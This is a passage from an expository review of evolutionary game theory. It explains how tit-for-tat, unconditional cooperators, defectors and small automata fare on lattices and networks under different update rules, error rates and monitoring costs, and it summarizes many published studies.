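which means b/c > 5. With death-birth updating, H is (9b − 11c)/10, and the same two steps give thresholds of 1.63 and 2.33. The following table adds imitation and the case of a single TFT player in a large population of defectors.

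| Smallest b/c for k = 4, w = 0.5 | TFT is stable | One TFT player has a better-than-neutral chance | TFT beats ALLD at every share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 2 | 4 | Never |
| Birth-death, pairwise comparison | 2.33 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Imitation | 1.8 | 2.28 | 2.82 |
| Death-birth | 1.63 | 1.97 | 2.33 |

The last column shows the biggest change from the well-mixed population, where ALLD is always stable against TFT. On a network, TFT can have the advantage over ALLD at every frequency under each of the four rules.

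How much this matters depends on b/c. At b = 2.2c, TFT would need to start with more than 83% of the players to win in a well-mixed population, about 40% under imitation and 10% under death-birth. Under birth-death, it would lose from any starting share. At b = 4c, TFT would need 33% in a well-mixed population and 17% under birth-death, and it would win from any starting share under the other two rules. Birth-death updating hinders TFT when b/c is below (2 − w)/w, which is 3 in this case, and helps it when b/c is above that value.

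### From long games to a single round

The same algebra gives general thresholds for b/c:

| Rule | TFT is stable | TFT beats ALLD at every share |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-death, pairwise comparison | (k − w)/((k − 1)w) | (k − (k − 1)w)/w |
| Death-birth | (k² − w)/(k + (k² − k − 1)w) | (k² − (k² − k − 1)w)/(k + w) |

The birth-death condition for stability has a simple interpretation. It is equivalent to

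(k − 1)a11 + a12 > (k − 1)a21 + a22,

which compares a TFT player and a defector on either side of an edge. The TFT player has one defector for a neighbour, the defector also has one defector for a neighbour, and all their other neighbours play TFT. Although the derivation requires at least three neighbours, setting k = 2 in either birth-death formula gives (2 − w)/w, which is the edge condition for the ring.

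If w = 0, TFT is again just ALLC, and both death-birth formulas reduce to

b/c > k.

This well-known rule gives the condition for cooperators without memory to win because of their location alone. With four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost. Imitation requires b/c > k + 2. Both birth-death thresholds grow without limit as w approaches zero, so at w = 0 no benefit is large enough. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) found in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that, under weak selection, birth-death updating never favours one-round cooperation, whatever the starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors.

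Ohtsuki and Nowak calculated the thresholds for several combinations of w and k. These are the values of b/c for very short games (w = 0.1) and for games of ten rounds on average (w = 0.9):

| | Birth-death, k = 3 | Birth-death, k = 10 | Death-birth, k = 3 | Death-birth, k = 10 | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, w = 0.1 | 14.5 | 11 | 2.54 | 5.29 | 10 |
| Stable, w = 0.9 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
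| Better-than-neutral newcomer, w = 0.1 | 21.25 | 25.55 | 2.67 | 7.21 | 28 |
| Better-than-neutral newcomer, w = 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| Ahead at every share, w = 0.1 | 28 | 91 | 2.74 | 9.02 | Never |
| Ahead at every share, w = 0.9 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 1.15 | 1.83 | Never |

In very short games, the update rule strongly affects whether TFT is stable. With three neighbours, TFT becomes stable at b/c = 2.54 under one rule but only at 14.5 under the other. In ten-round games, all the stability thresholds lie between 1.08 and 1.17, because retaliation already provides most of TFT's stability. A model with long games therefore reveals little about the effect of the update rule if it only tests whether an established TFT population survives.

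Even in long games, the number of neighbours affects whether TFT can win from any starting share. At w = 0.9, the threshold for this under death-birth updating rises from 1.15 with three neighbours to 10.81 with a hundred. Under birth-death updating, more neighbours make TFT easier to keep but harder to establish. At w = 0.1, going from three to ten neighbours lowers the threshold for stability from 14.5 to 11 but raises the threshold for an advantage at every share from 28 to 91.

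### If more partners mean more mistakes

Because a player with more partners has more to remember, Ohtsuki and Nowak also considered TFT players who make the wrong move more often as the number of partners, k, rises. In this version, the game never ends, defectors make no mistakes, and a TFT player errs in each round with probability k/(2(k + m)), where the constant m is the number of partners at which the error rate reaches one quarter. As k becomes very large, the error rate approaches one half and TFT players move almost at random.

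For m = 10, a TFT player with three neighbours errs in about 12% of rounds, one with ten neighbours in 25%, and one with a hundred neighbours in 45%. Under death-birth updating, a single TFT newcomer has a better-than-neutral chance if b/c is above 1.29 with three neighbours, 2.79 with ten, and 23.5 with a hundred. Under birth-death updating, the thresholds are 1.68, 3.73 and 30.7. In an endless game without mistakes, any b/c above 1 would be enough.

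Ohtsuki and Nowak conclude that, with realistic errors, direct reciprocity works only among people who each have a few regular partners. That conclusion depends mainly on the assumption about memory, not on the network. If TFT players erred in 12% of rounds no matter how many partners they had, the threshold would be only about 1.9 in a well-mixed population. The model does not test whether errors really rise this steeply when players have more partners to remember.

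### Loops and stronger selection

The formula for H comes from pair approximation, which ignores short loops in the network. McAvoy and Hauert expect this method to be accurate on large random regular networks, where every player has k randomly placed neighbours and short loops are rare. Grids have many short loops. On a square grid with four neighbours, players at diagonally opposite corners of a small square share two neighbours. On a grid with eight neighbours, two randomly chosen neighbours of the same player have a 3/7 chance of being each other's neighbours.

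Loops in the network can make pair approximation much less accurate. For the one-round donation game on a four-neighbour grid, it predicts that cooperators will last until c reaches 29% of b − c, but in Hauert and Szabó's simulations the threshold was only 2.1%. Pair approximation also predicts the same threshold for every network with the same k, although cooperators in the simulations did significantly better on random regular networks than on the grid.

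The same simulations show that assuming weak selection can change the results. Hauert and Szabó used a form of pairwise comparison in which players strongly preferred better-scoring strategies, and cooperators survived if the benefit was large enough. Under weak selection, pairwise comparison never favours one-round cooperation, however large the benefit.

The formulas are more accurate for TFT against ALLD. With the usual payoffs and eight neighbours, the birth-death formulas predict that TFT is stable above w = 0.52 and has the advantage above w = 0.82, whatever its share of the population. Nakamaru and colleagues calculated thresholds of 0.49 and 0.77 for their own rule, which belongs to the same group but has much stronger selection. Both pairs of numbers come from pair approximation, so their closeness is evidence only about the effect of selection strength. But Nakamaru and colleagues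 also ran simulations on a 20 × 20 grid, loops included, and found roughly similar thresholds. With death-birth updating, the weak-selection thresholds for the same game would fall to 0.43 and 0.69.

### All at once or one at a time

Nowak and May's 1992 model differs from all four rules in that players always copy the highest scorer nearby and all do so at the same moment. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected to this simultaneous updating in their 1993 paper, *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*. They argued that people in social systems seldom act at the same moment and often have late or imperfect information, so a simulation that updates everyone together may produce patterns that don't occur in reality.

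To test this, Huberman and Glance repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations on a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators with a single defector in the middle. When all players updated together, defection spread in an intricate, symmetrical pattern, and both strategies were still present after 217 generations. They then let at most one player update at a time, always using current scores, while keeping the average number of updates per generation the same. Within about a hundred generations, every player was a defector. The result was the same whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector.

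They also tried updating players one at a time on the basis of old scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived. Simultaneous updating also has such a delay, because players respond to a situation that their neighbours are changing at the same time. But Huberman and Glance warned that a model with delays can behave in complicated ways of its own, so the presence of a delay does not by itself justify updating everyone together.

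Nowak and May replied in 1994, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, in *More Spatial Games*. They compared discrete with continuous time, deterministic with random copying, and regular with irregular arrangements of players. They found that cooperators could persist if the rule gave extra weight to the most successful neighbours, or if sites surrounded by low scorers sometimes stayed empty. They concluded more generally that local interaction can keep cooperators and defectors together where random mixing would eliminate one of them. This answers the charge that cooperation depends entirely on all players updating at the same time, though the copying rule still has to meet certain conditions.

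Later studies varied both the timing of updates and the copying rule to separate their effects. In *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games* (2002), Hauert ran a wide range of games on a 51 × 51 grid with four or eight neighbours per player. Simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating gave similar results for most games. Randomness in copying mattered more, and increasing it brought outcomes closer to those of a well-mixed population. Hauert nevertheless concluded that space could promote cooperation in a small but important range of Prisoner's Dilemmas.

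Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, considered those simulations too short. Hauert had let each run settle for 24 generations and then averaged over another 24, which Roca and colleagues put at less than a tenth of the time needed when copying is random. Their longer simulations matched Hauert's results on timing. Even when players always copied the best scorer, updating them one at a time changed the outcome for only some games. Huberman and Glance had chosen one of those games, so their result was correct but not typical. These tests all used one-round games, although Oliver Kirchkamp has also varied timing in repeated games with many strategies.

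Roca and colleagues disagreed with Hauert about the copying rule. They found that in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the benefit of a lattice practically disappeared unless players always copied their best-scoring neighbour. The rules that failed to help included a version of imitation updating with strong selection. They also included a rule where players looked at one random neighbour and copied it only if it had scored higher, with a probability proportional to the difference.

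The outlook is better for TFT. Roca and colleagues found that in games where each strategy is stable once it is common, lattices with six or eight neighbours promoted cooperation under all their copying rules, though sometimes only weakly. TFT against ALLD is such a game whenever w is high enough for TFT to be stable in a well-mixed population. With the usual payoffs and w = 0.8, it falls well inside the range they simulated. But they averaged cooperation over the whole range, which can hide individual games in which the lattice reduces cooperation. Ohtsuki and Nowak's birth-death results imply that, under weak selection, this should happen in games just long enough for TFT to be stable in a well-mixed population but too short for it to do better than ALLD in an even mix.

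## Adding unconditional cooperators to tit-for-tat and defectors

Because ALLC earns as much as TFT when there are no defectors, ALLC players can build up inside a TFT cluster, where a defector who arrives later can exploit them without retaliation. This weakness does not appear in models with only TFT and ALLD. With all three strategies on a lattice, TFT may still drive out the defectors, but the three may also keep displacing one another across the grid indefinitely.

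### Tit-for-tat as the third strategy

Szabó, Antal and colleagues (2000), in *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, studied lattices in one, two and three dimensions. They took Nowak and May's payoffs, with R = 1, P = S = 0 and T between 1 and 2. They also assumed that players change strategy very rarely compared with how often they play, so only the pattern after the first round matters. The average payoffs per round are then:

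| Payoff to | Partner plays ALLC | Partner plays ALLD | Partner plays TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ALLD | T | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each player adds up its payoffs from its nearest neighbours (four on a square grid). One random player at a time then looks at one random neighbour and copies its strategy only if the neighbour earned more.

When the lattice started with only ALLC and ALLD, defectors took over in every dimension, whatever the value of T. On a line, a defector next to a cooperator always earns more than that cooperator. On a square grid, a cooperator on a straight front earns 3 and the defector opposite earns only T, so the cooperator can take the defector's site. But a cooperator who takes a site beyond the front has one cooperating neighbour, earns 1, and eventually loses the site. If two such cooperators appear with a single defector between them, that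 defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. It can then take the site of the cooperator behind it, who earns 3, and from there defectors can take the rest of the row.

When the starting mix on a large lattice also included TFT, the defectors disappeared instead. At first they may replace ALLC players, but as those become scarce, the defectors' payoffs fall towards zero, while two neighbouring TFT players still earn 1 from each other. TFT then spreads through the defectors' territory. In a companion paper, *On the Role of External Constraints*, the same group found that the final proportions of TFT and ALLC depend on the starting mix. Once the last defector has gone, every player on the square grid earns 4 and nobody has a better-scoring neighbour to copy, so the state is absorbing even though two strategies remain.

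Szabó and colleagues also worked out how large a group of TFT players needs to be. On a line, four in a row are enough. A defector between an ALLC player and the TFT player at the end of the row earns T and can take the site of that TFT player, who earns 1. But the defector on the captured site has only a defector and a TFT player as neighbors, so it earns nothing. The two TFT players in the middle each earn at least 1 and begin to take sites back.

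In two dimensions, a 4 × 4 block has the same effect. Even if defectors replace the outer ring, each of the four players in the middle still has two TFT neighbours and earns at least 2. According to Szabó and colleagues, a defector beside this core can have only one ALLC neighbour, just outside the original block. It therefore earns at most T, which is less than 2, and cannot displace the core.

This argument has a small gap, because an ALLC player could later move into the outer ring and give the defector a second victim, raising its score to 2T. It also requires much more TFT than seems necessary. If a third of the players start as TFT, the chance that a given 4 × 4 block contains only TFT is one in 3¹⁶, or about one in 43 million. A random grid would need roughly 6,600 sites on a side to contain one such block on average. The companion paper's grids had only 200 to 1,500 sites on a side,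 and TFT still eliminated the defectors, so smaller or less regular clusters must usually be enough.

In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, TFT and ALLC players always earn the same amount, so the ratio between them never changes. Defectors do better than both if (T − 1) times the share of ALLC is greater than the share of TFT. At T = 1.5, for example, defectors take over if ALLC players outnumber TFT players by more than two to one, and otherwise die out. On a lattice, defectors can eliminate the ALLC players around them while TFT clusters survive, so a starting ratio that favours defectors need not last.

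### Forcing some players to cooperate

Szabó and colleagues then added outside pressure to cooperate. When a player updates, it becomes an ALLC player with probability p and otherwise follows the usual copying rule. This could represent a government that makes randomly chosen people cooperate, or a community in which newcomers with a more cooperative upbringing replace older members. The pressure acts as a one-way mutation that can restore ALLC but not TFT or ALLD.

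If the lattice starts with only ALLC and ALLD, this pressure always increases cooperation. With TFT present as well, a small amount of pressure reduces it. At p = 0, a large square grid ends up with no defectors at all. At small positive values of p, some defectors survive, and their share rises in proportion to p. These are the values of p that separate the possible outcomes on the square grid:

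| Temptation | All three persist | Only ALLC and ALLD persist | Only ALLC persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| T between 1 and 1.5 | p below 0.112 | p from 0.112 to 0.297 | p above 0.297 |
| T between 1.5 and 2 | p below 0.133 | p from 0.133 to 0.368 | p above 0.368 |

For T above 1.5, the average payoff reaches its lowest point where TFT dies out, at p = 0.133. Stronger pressure then increases cooperation, but p must exceed 0.368 before the defectors disappear completely, as they do with no pressure. The resulting population is much less secure because it consists entirely of ALLC players, whom a single defector could exploit.

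A new ALLC player in an area of TFT players earns as much as they do, so copying does not remove it. More ALLC players accumulate until large areas contain hardly anyone who retaliates. Defectors then invade from a neighbouring area, TFT players spread in behind them, and ALLC players start accumulating there again. The typical width of the areas that TFT and ALLC share is proportional to 1/p, and so is the time between successive invasions of a site.

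The companion paper compares this one-way pressure with random changes, in which a player switches to either of the other two strategies with equal probability. At p = 0.02, TFT dominated the grid under random changes. New defectors kept invading patches of ALLC while they were still small, and TFT players then retook those sites. For small p, the average payoff was higher with random changes than with forced cooperation, even though some random changes created defectors.

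TFT is even more vulnerable in a well-mixed population, where any p above zero eliminates it. At p = 0.1, the calculated population is 89% ALLD and 11% ALLC. On the square grid, TFT survives the same pressure because its players cluster and often earn more than the ALLC players whom defectors exploit elsewhere.

On a line, however, TFT died out at every value of p above zero that Szabó and colleagues tried. At p = 0.01, they estimate that defectors advance into ALLC territory at 0.485 sites per time step, while TFT advances into defector territory at 0.445. TFT players behind a moving group of defectors therefore cannot catch up with it and can eliminate it only by closing in from both sides. Below about p = 0.025, TFT clusters last long enough to do this before dying out themselves, leaving only ALLC. Between about 0.025 and 0.233, defectors outlast TFT and persist alongside ALLC. Above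 0.233, the pressure alone eliminates the defectors. The results in three dimensions resemble those for the square grid.

### Helping a strategy can benefit its enemy

On the square grid, forced cooperation creates cyclic dominance, as in rock-paper-scissors. ALLC displaces TFT, TFT displaces ALLD, and ALLD displaces ALLC.

*Evolutionary games on graphs* explains why helping one strategy in such a cycle tends to benefit the strategy that replaces it. If ALLC replaces TFT faster, fewer TFT players remain to displace defectors, and the defectors have more ALLC players to exploit. In the simplest well-mixed model of a cycle, each strategy makes up a third of the population at equilibrium if all three replacements happen at the same rate. If ALLC replaces TFT twice as fast, ALLD's equilibrium share rises to one half, while ALLC and TFT each fall to one quarter.

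This also explains why forced cooperation has a different effect when TFT is present. When ALLC and ALLD are the only strategies, more ALLC means less ALLD, but when TFT is included, the new ALLC players partly replace the TFT players who were limiting the number of defectors.

### When tit-for-tat has a cost

No outside pressure is needed if TFT players lose a small part of their payoff that ALLC players keep. A TFT player has to watch each partner and remember its last move, while an ALLC player does neither. *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009) adds a monitoring cost, m, to the same simplified payoffs. A TFT player earns 1 − m from a TFT or ALLC partner and −m from a defector. The payoffs to ALLC and ALLD do not change.

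ALLC now displaces TFT because it gets the same cooperation without losing m. ALLD displaces ALLC unless T is close to 1. The last step of the cycle, from ALLD back to TFT, depends on clustering. In a large well-mixed population, a rare TFT player gets −m from almost everyone it meets, while defectors get 0 from each other, so TFT becomes rarer and the cycle cannot continue.

On a square grid, a TFT player on a straight front has three TFT neighbours and one defector. It earns 3 − 4m, while the defector opposite earns 0, so TFT has the advantage if m is below 0.75. This threshold falls to 0.5 for a TFT player at the corner of a block, which has only two TFT neighbours, and to 0.25 for one with a single TFT neighbour.

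Szolnoki and colleagues used a noisy copying rule. One random player tries to pass its strategy to a random neighbour and succeeds with probability

1/(1 + exp(−d/0.1)),

where d is how much more the first player earned than the neighbour. It succeeds half the time when the two scores are equal, 73% of the time when it is ahead by 0.1, and 99% of the time when it is ahead by 0.5. A player who is behind by 0.1 still succeeds 27% of the time. Under the 2000 model's rule, it would never succeed.

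They ran simulations on populations ranging from 400 × 400 to 5,000 × 5,000 players, starting with equal chances of each strategy at every site. They then drew a phase diagram, a map of which strategies persist at each combination of T and m. On the square grid it has three regions:

- If m is low enough, all three strategies persist, and this is possible across the whole range of T from 1 to 2.
- If m is too high, ALLD usually takes over the entire grid.
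- If T is close to 1 and m is not very small, TFT dies out but ALLC and ALLD coexist. The value of m then makes no further difference, because nobody is paying it.

At T = 1.99, all three strategies persist if m is below 0.468, a cost of almost half what a player earns from mutual cooperation. This threshold is close to 0.5, where a TFT player at a corner would only break even with defectors, although real clusters have many other shapes.

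The highest cost that TFT can bear rises with T, the temptation to defect. Defectors cannot exploit TFT in this model, and a higher T makes ALLD displace ALLC faster, which helps TFT because ALLC is the strategy that displaces it. As with forced cooperation, helping one strategy benefits the strategy that displaces it.

### Steady shares on a grid, oscillations on a random network

On the square grid, the overall shares of the three strategies stabilize even though individual sites keep changing. While ALLC is replacing TFT in one region, defectors are spreading through ALLC in another and TFT is spreading in a third. These local changes are out of step, so they mostly cancel out across a large grid.

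Szolnoki and colleagues repeated the simulations on random regular networks, again with four neighbours per player. Randomly rewiring the links of the square grid can produce such a network. Strategies can then spread between distant parts of the population in a few steps, so changes in different places can synchronize. When T is high enough, the shares of all three strategies oscillate across the whole population.

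With m = 0.1, these oscillations start small and grow as T rises, until the population swings between almost all ALLC, almost all TFT and almost all ALLD. With m = 0.2, the largest swings appear suddenly after a very small increase in T.

Changing m can also start or stop the oscillations. In a network of 25 million players at T = 1.6, the shares oscillated at m = 0.01 but were steady at m = 0.08. They oscillated again at 0.125, with larger swings at 0.15 and 0.17, and were steady again at 0.25. At still higher values of m, ALLD took over. Near this transition, almost all players can be defectors most of the time, with only brief returns to ALLC and TFT.

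The outcome therefore depends on more than the number of neighbours. Pair approximation correctly predicts oscillations on the random network. Szolnoki and colleagues needed a more detailed approximation, which tracks 2 × 2 blocks of sites, to represent the short loops of the square grid. It correctly predicts steady shares of each strategy there.

*Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) reviews similar results for rock-paper-scissors models. If a lattice has enough long-distance links, the oscillations can become so large that two strategies die out. The review concludes that coexistence depends less on having few neighbours than on the strategies being spread out in space. Experiments with bacteria provide some support, since three competing strains of *E. coli* can coexist when they grow in fixed positions on a Petri dish.

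### Cycles without a lattice

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that well-mixed finite populations with mutation can cycle through the same three strategies, from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. In some cases, the population spent almost all of its time at TFT over a long period. This was surprising because ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium among the three, meaning that a player who switches away from it while everyone else uses it always does worse.

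Among defectors in this model, TFT has to overcome both the usual loss in the first round and a further reduction in payoff for the complexity of remembering its partner's moves, as the payoffs in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) show for the same set-up.

A few TFT players among defectors therefore usually disappear. But mutation keeps producing more of them, and in a finite population their share occasionally rises by chance above the level at which TFT does better than ALLD. Once TFT is common, ALLC can spread because it avoids the complexity cost, and defectors can then spread as well.

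Szolnoki and colleagues present their lattice model as an extension of this work in which cooperation can survive without mutation. Their simulations included a tiny mutation rate to prevent accidental extinctions, but their approximate calculations had no mutation and gave a similar phase diagram. On a large lattice, clustering allows TFT to spread among defectors without first needing a chance increase in numbers. Each strategy also survives somewhere on the lattice, so copying can return it to places where it has died out. In the well-mixed population, by contrast, a strategy that has disappeared can come back only through mutation.

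The costs in the two models are not directly comparable. The complexity cost applies once per game, so its effect per round shrinks as games get longer. The monitoring cost applies to the average payoff per round, so it matters just as much in long games. With R = 1 and m = 0.1, the monitoring cost over ten rounds would total 1, which is what a player earns from one round of mutual cooperation.

### When the weakest strategy takes over

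Cyclic dominance on a lattice doesn't always last. In *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which one strategy wins because it is so weak against another. They simulated the donation game on a 600 × 600 grid with four neighbours per player and a noisy copying rule like the 2009 model's. Like TFT, their third strategy gives nothing to defectors, but it gives different amounts to ALLC players and to its own kind.

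With c at 10% of b, ALLC could not survive when ALLD was the only other strategy. Wang and colleagues added reciprocators who gave ALLC players 1.5 times the usual donation and gave one another the usual amount. All three strategies then coexisted through cyclic dominance. When the reciprocators gave one another only a tenth of the usual amount, they eventually took over the grid.

If b = 1 and c = 0.1, an ALLC player gains 1.4 from each reciprocator it meets, while two of these less generous reciprocators gain only 0.09 each when they meet. ALLC therefore displaces them very quickly and leaves only a few isolated clusters. Without enough reciprocators to hold defectors back, ALLD then eliminates ALLC. The surviving reciprocators have a small advantage over defectors, who get nothing from them. With no ALLC players left to interfere, the reciprocators slowly spread across the grid.

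The slow spread is essential because it makes the few remaining clusters less likely to meet ALLC players before those players die out. Wang and colleagues' analysis shows that the reciprocators do not take over at these values in a well-mixed population, where any player can meet any other.

The result also relies on the absence of mutation. A single new ALLC player among the winning reciprocators would gain 1.4 from each of its four neighbours. Each neighbour would gain 0.85 from the ALLC player but only 0.09 from each of its other three neighbours, so ALLC would tend to spread again. Even without mutation, the winning reciprocators earn only 0.09 from each interaction, a tenth of what they would earn if everyone played ALLC.

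### Leaving out the first round

The 2000 and 2009 models both leave out the first round between TFT and ALLD. TFT normally loses P − S in that round, which is zero here because P equals S, but the payoff tables also omit the defector's gain of T.

If the game continues with probability w, that gain adds an average of (1 − w)T per round to the defector's payoff from each TFT neighbour. This is small in long games but can matter in short ones. At w = 0.8 and T = 1.5, a defector would average 0.3 per round from a TFT player instead of zero.

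The extra payoff weakens the argument about the 4 × 4 block. A defector next to the core might have one ALLC and three TFT neighbours, which would give it T + 3(1 − w)T per round. This stays below the 2 that a TFT player in the core is guaranteed only if the expected number of rounds is greater than 3T/(2 − T), which is 9 at T = 1.5 and 57 at T = 1.9. TFT might still win in shorter games, but the block would no longer guarantee it.

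The first round would also lower the maximum monitoring cost, m, at which a TFT player could earn more than a defector. At T = 1.99 and w = 0.9, a defector beside the corner of a TFT block would average about 0.2 per round from the corner player. The corner player would then earn more than the defector only if m were below 0.45, instead of 0.5.

Szolnoki and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models included the first-round loss, which made those models harder to analyse. They also checked that their results do not depend on P and S being equal. With S = −0.05 on the random network, the phase diagram kept the same layout, although the boundaries moved. The negative S makes ALLC's losses to defectors more realistic, but the model still leaves out the first round between TFT and ALLD.

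*A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* did simulate every round. Players on a 128 × 128 grid played 2,000 rounds with each of their eight neighbours and then copied the highest scorer nearby. When nobody made mistakes, TFT became by far the most common strategy within a few tens of updates. This agrees with the model from 2000, but the defector's first-round gain adds only T/2,000 to its average payoff in a game this long.

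## Which reciprocal strategies do well when many compete

TFT has other possible rivals besides ALLD and ALLC. Some forgive some defections, some never forgive any, and some alternate between cooperating and defecting whatever the partner does. When dozens of strategies start on the same grid, a strategy's average score against all of them poorly predicts whether it will survive, because copying soon surrounds the survivors with players using the same strategy.

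### Axelrod's tournament on a grid

Robert Axelrod made TFT famous with two computer tournaments in which entrants submitted programs to play the repeated game. He also put tournament entries on the 1984 grid, where players copied their most successful neighbour and no other strategy could enter. Kirchkamp (1995), in *Spatial Evolution of Automata in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, reports that most of the survivors were strategies that also succeeded when anyone could meet anyone. But a few had been only middling in that setting, where they did well against copies of themselves and less well against others. On the grid, they formed clusters where they met only copies of themselves.

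Suppose one strategy averages 3 points a round against its own kind and 2 against everything else, while a rival averages 2.6 against everyone. The first strategy falls behind when it is rare in a well-mixed population. On a grid where each player has four neighbours, though, a player at the edge of its cluster might have three neighbours of its own kind and score 11 points a round in total, while the rival scores 10.4.

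Axelrod's players all copied strategies at the same time and then restarted their games with no memory of earlier rounds. Kirchkamp thought this was rarely realistic and built a model in which players change strategy at different times and their neighbours remember earlier rounds.

### Twenty-six small automata

Kirchkamp's players use automata with at most two states. A two-state automaton cooperates in one state and defects in the other, and the partner's last move determines which state comes next. Grim, for example, starts in the cooperating state and moves permanently to the defecting state after the partner's first defection. There are 32 ways to choose the starting state and the four transitions. Eight of the resulting automata never leave the starting state, so they amount to two strategies, ALLC and ALLD. That leaves 26 different strategies, including TFT and WSLS.

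Each player used the same automaton with all its neighbours but kept a separate state for each one, so it could cooperate with one neighbour while punishing another. Most of the roughly 60,000 simulations used an 80 × 80 grid with joined edges and eight neighbours per player. Every run began with random proportions of the 26 automata placed at random sites, with an average of about 250 players per automaton. Players then changed strategy only by copying a neighbour, so an automaton that died out could not return.

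Kirchkamp fixed T at 1 and P at 0, and varied R between 0 and 1 and S over negative values. On this scale, the usual payoffs become R = 0.5 and S = −0.25, and the donation game has R = 1 − c/b and S = −c/b. In most runs, each player adopted the strategy with the highest average payoff in its neighbourhood. Results were mostly similar when players instead copied the single highest-scoring player.

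In Kirchkamp's preferred version, each pair of neighbours played in a given period with probability one half, and each player reconsidered its strategy after a random interval of 20 to 28 periods. A player that adopted a new automaton started it in its initial state with every neighbour, but the neighbours' automata stayed in their current states.

This memory can disrupt cooperation between two players who now use the same strategy. Suppose a player has defected against a Grim neighbour and then switches to Grim itself. It opens by cooperating, but the neighbour is already defecting, so from the next round both defect permanently. If both used TFT, the same start would make them take turns defecting. A change of strategy can therefore do the same damage as an execution error, although this model has no execution errors.

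### Blinkers and the Grim strategy

One of the 26 automata, which Kirchkamp calls blinker, cooperates and defects by turns regardless of the partner. Against Grim, it gets two rounds of cooperation from its partner and then none:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| Blinker | C | D | C | D | C | D |

Blinker, which alternates between cooperation and defection, survived in a wide range of games even though it looks hopeless. This happened when every pair of neighbours played in every period. Players were most likely to copy a blinker when it had just defected and scored well. The copy began by cooperating just as the original returned to cooperation, so whole clusters alternated in step. When a cluster defected, it exploited everyone around it at once, and many neighbours could copy it. Its members scored badly in the next period,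 but few of them happened to be reconsidering their strategy then.

Random interaction desynchronized the blinkers, and they almost disappeared from the Prisoner's Dilemma. They persisted mainly where T + S is greater than 2R, so that taking turns yields a higher payoff than mutual cooperation. *Stochastic interactions increase cooperation in a spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bausch, 2015) later compared fixed with random interaction among players with up to four neighbours, and likewise found more cooperation under random interaction.

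Grim survived in most games under both kinds of timing, and where cooperation was incomplete it usually earned more than the average player. A new Grim player cooperates at first, which raises its neighbours' scores and helps strategies such as blinker to spread. It then defects against them for as long as they last, while they go on cooperating every other round. Kirchkamp concludes from this pairing that exploiters in general have to support their victims at least sometimes, because victims who never did well would copy another strategy and leave the exploiter with nobody to exploit.

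### Judging a strategy by one period or by many

Kirchkamp also varied which payoffs players used to judge success. Players with short memory looked only at payoffs from the current period, while those with long memory averaged each neighbour's payoffs over the whole time the neighbour had used its current strategy.

Short memory favours strategies with erratic payoffs. Suppose a lone player's payoff is high in half of all periods and low in the rest, with an average below the steady payoff of its eight neighbours. If each player reconsiders about once in 24 periods, the erratic player has a 1 in 48 chance per period of giving up its strategy, because it does so only if it reconsiders during a bad period. Each neighbour has the same chance of reconsidering during a good period and copying the strategy, so the expected number of new copies per period is 8 in 48. The strategy spreads although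 it earns less on average, however bad the bad periods are. With long memory, good and bad periods nearly cancel out, and the strategy spreads only if its average payoff is above or very close to that of its neighbours.

In the simulations, one-sided exploitation was much more common with short memory. It even occurred in games with R below P, where cooperation benefits neither the pair nor the individual. Long memory confined it almost entirely to games in which taking turns pays better than mutual cooperation. Memory length also matters to the dispute over simultaneous updating, because random timing removed most cooperation between ALLC and ALLD players with short memory but very little with long memory.

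### How much cooperation remained

When ALLC and ALLD were the only strategies, cooperation survived only when R was close to 1 and S was close to 0. With all 26 automata, it survived in far more games. If neighbours played in every period and had short memory, mutual cooperation prevailed when R was above two thirds, which in the donation game means a benefit more than three times the cost. Random interaction extended this range. With long memory, the sucker's payoff mattered more, and the more players lost from being exploited, the higher R had to be for cooperation to prevail.

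Kirchkamp attributes the improvement to strategies such as TFT, which cooperate inside a cluster and cannot be exploited indefinitely at its border. But most of the evidence is about how often players cooperated, and the paper follows only Grim and blinker in detail, so it does not establish that TFT was the most common cooperative automaton.

The benefit depended on copying from nearby players as well as playing with them. On a 21 × 21 grid, Kirchkamp kept the eight playing partners but let players learn from further and further away. Cooperation declined gradually, and it survived in a much smaller range of games once players could learn from the entire population. Adding playing partners also reduced cooperation. The shape of the lattice hardly mattered. Populations of 4,096 players cooperated in almost the same range of games on a line, a square, a cube and a four-dimensional lattice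 when everyone had roughly 80 to 125 neighbours.

These results held on grids of up to 160 × 160 players. Most runs lasted 1,000 to 2,000 periods, and another 2,000 runs of 20,000 periods ended the same way. The simulations did not include execution errors, which is a more serious limitation, particularly for Grim.

### What one mistake does

The following table shows what happens when the first of two cooperating players defects by mistake and neither makes another mistake. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

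| | Two TFT players | Two WSLS players | Two Grim players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Mistake | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| Next round | C, D | D, D | C, D |
| Second round after | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| Third round after | C, D | C, C | D, D |

A second mistake can restore cooperation between the TFT players, but it can equally turn the alternation into mutual defection. Over a very long game, each of the four combinations of moves occurs equally often, and with the usual payoffs the players average 2.25 points a round, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. The WSLS players resume cooperation after one round of mutual defection, whereas the Grim players never do.

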